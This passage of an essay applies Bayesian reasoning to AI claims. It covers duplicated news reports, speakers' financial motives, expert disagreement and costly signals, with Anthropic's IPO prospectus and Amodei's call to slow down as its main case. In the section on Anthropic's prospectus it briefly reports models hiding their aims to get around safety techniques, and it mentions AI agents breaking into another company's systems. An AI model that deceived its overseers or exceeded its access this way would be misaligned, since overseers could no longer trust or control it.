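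A copy that would have appeared whether or not the study was right has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the second article about METR's update. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that most company AI projects bring no return, and thinks a study like this one is three times as likely if the claim is true. The first report of the study raises their estimate to 75%. Four copies don't change it, because the combined ratio is still 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3. If they mistake the five reports for independent studies, the ratio becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 and their estimate rises to 99.6%.

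Repetition would add evidence if journalists checked the study first. If each of the four later outlets had a 90% chance of running the story when the claim was true and a 75% chance when it was false, each report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and together the four would raise the estimate to 86%. Outlets that repeat the wrong sample size evidently did not check the study.

Counting copies separately does even more harm when the source is discredited. Suppose all five reports were about the disowned MIT paper, and a reader treated them as independent and became 99.6% sure. If the reader then hears about the university's statement and discards only the report that the statement mentions, the other four still have a combined ratio of 81, which leaves the reader 98.8% sure. But all five reports relied on the same paper, so the reader should go back to 50%.

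## How much a speaker's interest should count

Claims about AI often come from people who gain if others believe them. That interest is relevant, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything they say. How much it matters depends on whether the statement can be checked without trusting the speaker, and on how likely the speaker was to make it anyway.

### Arguments and reports

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from, as in "Forecasts of rapid AI progress must be wrong because they come from Kurzweil's ideas about the singularity." The closely related circumstantial ad hominem is dismissing an argument because the person making it has something to gain, as in "Amodei sells AI, so we can ignore his argument that AI is dangerous."

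These are errors because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. The nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture did not need to consider what OpenAI stood to earn from it.

A speaker's interest is relevant when a claim rests only on the speaker's word. If an employee says that an unreleased model did a week's research alone, outsiders can't examine the model. They can only ask whether the employee is in a position to know, and whether the employee would say so even if it were false. An interest in being believed bears directly on the second question, so it's no fallacy to consider it. Courts also treat testimony differently from argument. A lawyer may ask whether somebody paid a witness, but a judge doesn't reject a lawyer's argument because the lawyer is paid.

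Many statements combine the two. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI development was heading towards recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), their evidence was that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Outsiders have to take those figures on trust, but anyone can question the step from more code to faster progress, for example by pointing out that eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the announcement was "marketing hype". That's a fair question about the figures, but answering it wouldn't settle whether the inference from them is sound.

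An author with a stake in the conclusion can build a valid argument from selected facts. A motive is therefore a good reason to look for what the author left out, but not a reason to ignore the argument.

### Putting numbers on a motive

Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. Suppose somebody gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested speaker would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so hearing the assertion raises the odds to even, or a 50% chance. An interested speaker would assert it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.76 if it were false. The ratio is then only 1.25, so the assertion raises the chance to about 24%.

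| Speaker | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Belief after an assertion | Belief after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Interested | 0.95 | 0.76 | 24% | 5% |
| Would say it either way | 1 | 1 | 20% | – |

A claim that the speaker would make whether or not it was true is no evidence either way, so belief stays at 20%. An assertion should lower belief only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. That could happen if a company hid its real breakthroughs from competitors and boasted only of imaginary ones, but a company willing to boast about an ability its model lacks would normally boast about a real one too.

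The last column applies when the speaker has to say yes or no. A denial from the interested speaker then counts slightly more than one from the disinterested witness, because it goes against what the speaker would like people to believe. If a company that profits from seeming advanced says its model failed at something, people should usually believe it.

Several interested speakers can provide stronger evidence than one. If four of them had each seen different evidence, their combined ratio would be about 2.4 and belief would rise to 38%. The heads of AI companies mostly see similar results and have similar incentives, so agreement among four of them would raise belief by less.

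The most important number here is 0.76, the chance that the speaker would make the claim even if it were false. It can only be estimated, and the speaker's record helps with that, but it's easy to discount for self-interest twice. Someone who already reads a company leader's "six months" as up to 18 months has corrected for whatever made such predictions late, including self-interest.

### Choosing between two experts

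Interest is only one of the things a layperson can consider when experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

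Elon Musk and Gary Marcus disagree about whether AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk's latest prediction was a short post, but in 2024 he supported an earlier version by pointing to software breakthroughs and to AI hardware that was growing about tenfold every year or faster. Marcus objects that AI still makes things up, can't write a prize-worthy novel, and has met roughly none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024. He wrote this shortly before OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Goldman thought a layperson who can't follow the science might still notice who answers the other side's points. Marcus does this better than Musk, who hasn't responded. But Goldman also warned that quick, confident answers may only show skill in debate.

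Other experts are divided. LEAP's median expert expects AGI around 2050, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35–65% chance of AI that at least matches the best experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027. Even those forecasters are much less certain than Musk, who says "will". Goldman adds that supporters who would believe someone whatever he said add nothing to his own testimony, so Musk's large following doesn't count as further evidence.

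Credentials don't help much here. Marcus has studied AI for decades, and Musk runs a company that builds it and can see results that outsiders can't.

Musk and Marcus both have interests, but Musk's is much larger. Marcus alleges that Musk's predictions keep missing in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Musk's SpaceX, which includes his AI business, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Marcus's interest lies in his reputation as a sceptic and his newsletter, whose readers expect scepticism.

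Musk's 2024 prediction was too optimistic, while Marcus dismissed an accurate forecast about mathematics as fantasy. Together, the five grounds favour doubting Musk's date, mainly because of his record and because forecasters who expect fast progress are less sure than he is. They give much less support to any prediction that AI will still be unable to do these things in 2030.

### What medicine has measured

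Researchers have measured the effect of interests more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of studies on the economics of new cancer drugs. Only one of the 20 studies funded by drug companies reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with nine of the 24 funded by non-profit organisations.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect in much more evidence. Their review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, was written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It combines 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 19–37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19–51%). Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

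The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference. The industry's studies were about as good as the others on most of them, and better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who was getting which treatment. A company can run a trial well and still tilt the result by comparing its drug with a weak rival or a badly chosen dose of a rival drug. It may also test more promising drugs, so bias may not explain all of the 27%.

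An invented example shows how large a discount this could justify. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials report success for 80% of drugs that work and 40% of drugs that don't. Independent trials then report success 60% of the time. If the industry rate is 27% higher, it is about 76%, which could mean 92% for drugs that work and 60% for drugs that don't. A favourable independent trial would raise the probability that a drug works from 50% to 67%, and a favourable industry trial would raise it to 61%. The industry result deserves less weight than the independent one, but it should still count.

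The comparison applies best to test scores that companies publish about their own models. A company can choose the benchmark, the tools and the number of attempts, as the 25% and 10% scores for o3 on FrontierMath showed. But nobody has compared thousands of company and independent tests of AI, so we have no reason to apply the 27% figure to AI scores. The result a company wants also depends on the test. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, while an AI company may want a high score in programming and a low one in making biological weapons.

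The comparison is even weaker for forecasts, because a drug trial has to treat patients and record what happens to them, while a chief executive can give 2028 as a forecast date without running any experiment.

### What a false statement would cost

One way to judge a speaker who has a stake in a claim is to ask what they would lose if it were false. Economists call an act a costly signal if people would lose more by doing it when their claim is false, and are therefore less likely to do it.

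| Kind of statement | What the speaker loses if it is false | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Almost nothing | Few people check it later |
| Dated forecast | Some reputation | The speaker can announce a later date |
| Bet | The stake | The stake may be trivial to a rich person |
| Investment | Part of the money | Much of it may belong to other people |
| Resignation that gives up shares | The shares, which are gone even if the statement is true | It shows belief, not knowledge |
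| Factual statement in a share prospectus | Damages, and in the worst case a prosecution | The law is stricter about facts than predictions |

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark gave at least a 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If that doesn't happen, a 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.36, which is poor but not terrible.

A bet makes the loss more concrete. At even odds, someone who gave Musk's prediction a 60% chance would gain $200,000 on average by accepting Marcus's million-dollar bet. Musk did not respond to the offer, but this is only weak evidence that he doubts his prediction, since a million dollars is very little to him. Bets also work badly for predictions of catastrophe, because nobody could collect the winnings if the catastrophe happened.

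Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That's about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company must expect its sales to grow enormously. But AI that is merely very useful could produce those sales, so the commitments aren't strong evidence that Anthropic expects AI to take over AI research.

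Resigning can cost people a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. (OpenAI later let people in his position keep their shares.) But he stood to lose the same amount whether his fears about AI were right or wrong, so his choice is evidence about AI only to the extent that he had good reasons for those fears.

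Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, shortly before the company was due to publish its prospectus. The State of AI describes safety resignations as a familiar genre and quotes Coxon's assurance that his was "not a marketing stunt". He could have said that whatever his motives, so a colleague's reply to him may be more informative. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Coxon said people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Their agreement is good evidence of what some of Anthropic's staff believe, since one of them left and the other stayed.

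### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus as part of a document called an S-1. Buyers can sue if it contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states on its cover that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. The threat of lawsuits is therefore the main reason to trust it.

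A company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk but has little to fear from mentioning one that never appears, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weaker evidence than its place in a legal document suggests, because careful lawyers might have included it even if the company's leaders thought the danger remote.

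Specific admissions are more informative, because a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing fact about itself. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". On 2 November it added that it had in the past been slow to notice a large acceleration in its own research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site.

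The date of that addition suggests the law had some effect. METR had just finished its work at Anthropic and published its assessment three days later, two weeks before the shares began trading. If Anthropic had said nothing about acceleration and its shares had later fallen, buyers could have argued that it had hidden what METR found.

Anthropic added in the same passage that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but that no existing model had crossed it. This wording suits the company because investors hear that self-improving AI is close, and the company doesn't have to admit that it has already passed a warning level in its own safety policy. IT之家 notes that sceptics will see the passage as promotion, since a prospectus also advertises the shares. The statement may still be true, though it conflicts with Cotra's conclusion from METR's assessment.

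A prospectus also covers only what matters to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it covers little of the risk to everyone else. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but a document meant to sell shares is likely to have a different emphasis. So if Anthropic's leaders sound more worried in their essays than in the prospectus, this doesn't show that the essays exaggerate.

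### A call to slow down before a share sale

On 12 September 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably. In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its expected range (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). At least four motives could explain the essay.

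| Motive | Why it would lead to a call for slower progress | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a disaster | Researchers would have more time to make AI safe | Opposing limits that others would have to obey too |
| Advertising | The product seems powerful and the company responsible | Playing down the danger when selling shares |
| Protecting a lead | Competitors would find it harder to catch up | Being behind |
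| Saving money | A slower race needs less spending | Promising to buy far more computing power |

Trent favours the explanation that the essay is advertising, and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. If the advertising were aimed at investors, we would expect Anthropic's prospectus to emphasise the danger. Nolan thinks the prospectus may contain the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public. But Mowshowitz read it closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This is some evidence against Trent's explanation, though the essay could still be advertising aimed at customers, recruits or politicians.

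The evidence about a lead is mixed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when the essay appeared. As for money, Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that investors may not like spending billions on a race to build the biggest models. However, a company that still has $800 billion of commitments has not yet saved any money.

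In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter post from the same day as his article, Karpf observes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay" the share sale. This is a reasonable point about Amodei's priorities and supports Karpf's view that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, but it doesn't refute Amodei's argument. Logicians treat "he doesn't act on it himself" as another circumstantial ad hominem. A sincere person might go ahead with the sale, believing that a careful company needs money to stay near the front. The prospectus gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could take investors' money without giving investors the power to demand that the company move faster.

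Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. That fits fear and greed equally well, since a frightened company and a greedy one might both refuse because their rivals would overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

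People at OpenAI, who had no Anthropic shares to sell, have made similar calls. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). A company loses sales when it cancels a product, so the cancellation is a stronger signal than an essay. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the company may have been more worried about lawsuits than about catastrophe.

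One person can have all these motives, and finding out which was strongest would change little. Suppose a reader would give Amodei's warning a 30% chance of being right if he is sincere and 20% if he isn't. If the reader thinks the two are equally likely, the warning has a 25% chance of being right. If new evidence makes the reader 90% sure that he is sincere, that rises only to 29%. The reader would probably learn more by checking Amodei's reasons, such as his prediction that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

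### The same motive, the opposite claim

One can check whether an appeal to someone's motives is fair by imagining that the person had said the opposite. If Amodei had written in September that AI was under control and that companies should press ahead, many critics would have answered that he was reassuring investors before a share sale. A critic who would explain either essay by the share sale has no reason to think that the sale made the real one more likely.

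If the share sale made it 80% likely that he would warn of danger, it left at most a 20% chance that he would offer reassurance. Critics who rely on the motive have to accept that a reassuring essay would have surprised them and that they would have given it extra weight.

Readers should also ask whether they hold the same kind of motive against people they agree with. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejects the idea that Amodei warns of danger to protect his market position, and sees a genuine sense of obligation. Someone who trusts this impression of Amodei's character should be willing to trust a similar impression of a sceptic. Marcus wants journalists to question Musk's motives, and they could reasonably question Marcus's as well, though his offer to bet a million dollars is a better answer than most commentators could give.

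Some people with no shares in Anthropic think its warnings are too mild. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a response to the June announcement arguing that the company had understated the risks of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. A reader who dismisses Anthropic's warning as salesmanship needs a different reason to dismiss the response.

Readers can treat speakers alike and still discount their claims by different amounts. Anthropic's founders own part of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and its staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A sceptic with a newsletter might lose some subscribers by changing sides. The founders' far larger stake is a good reason to think them more likely to make a convenient but false claim, but a reader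 should estimate that likelihood for the sceptic too, rather than assume it is zero.
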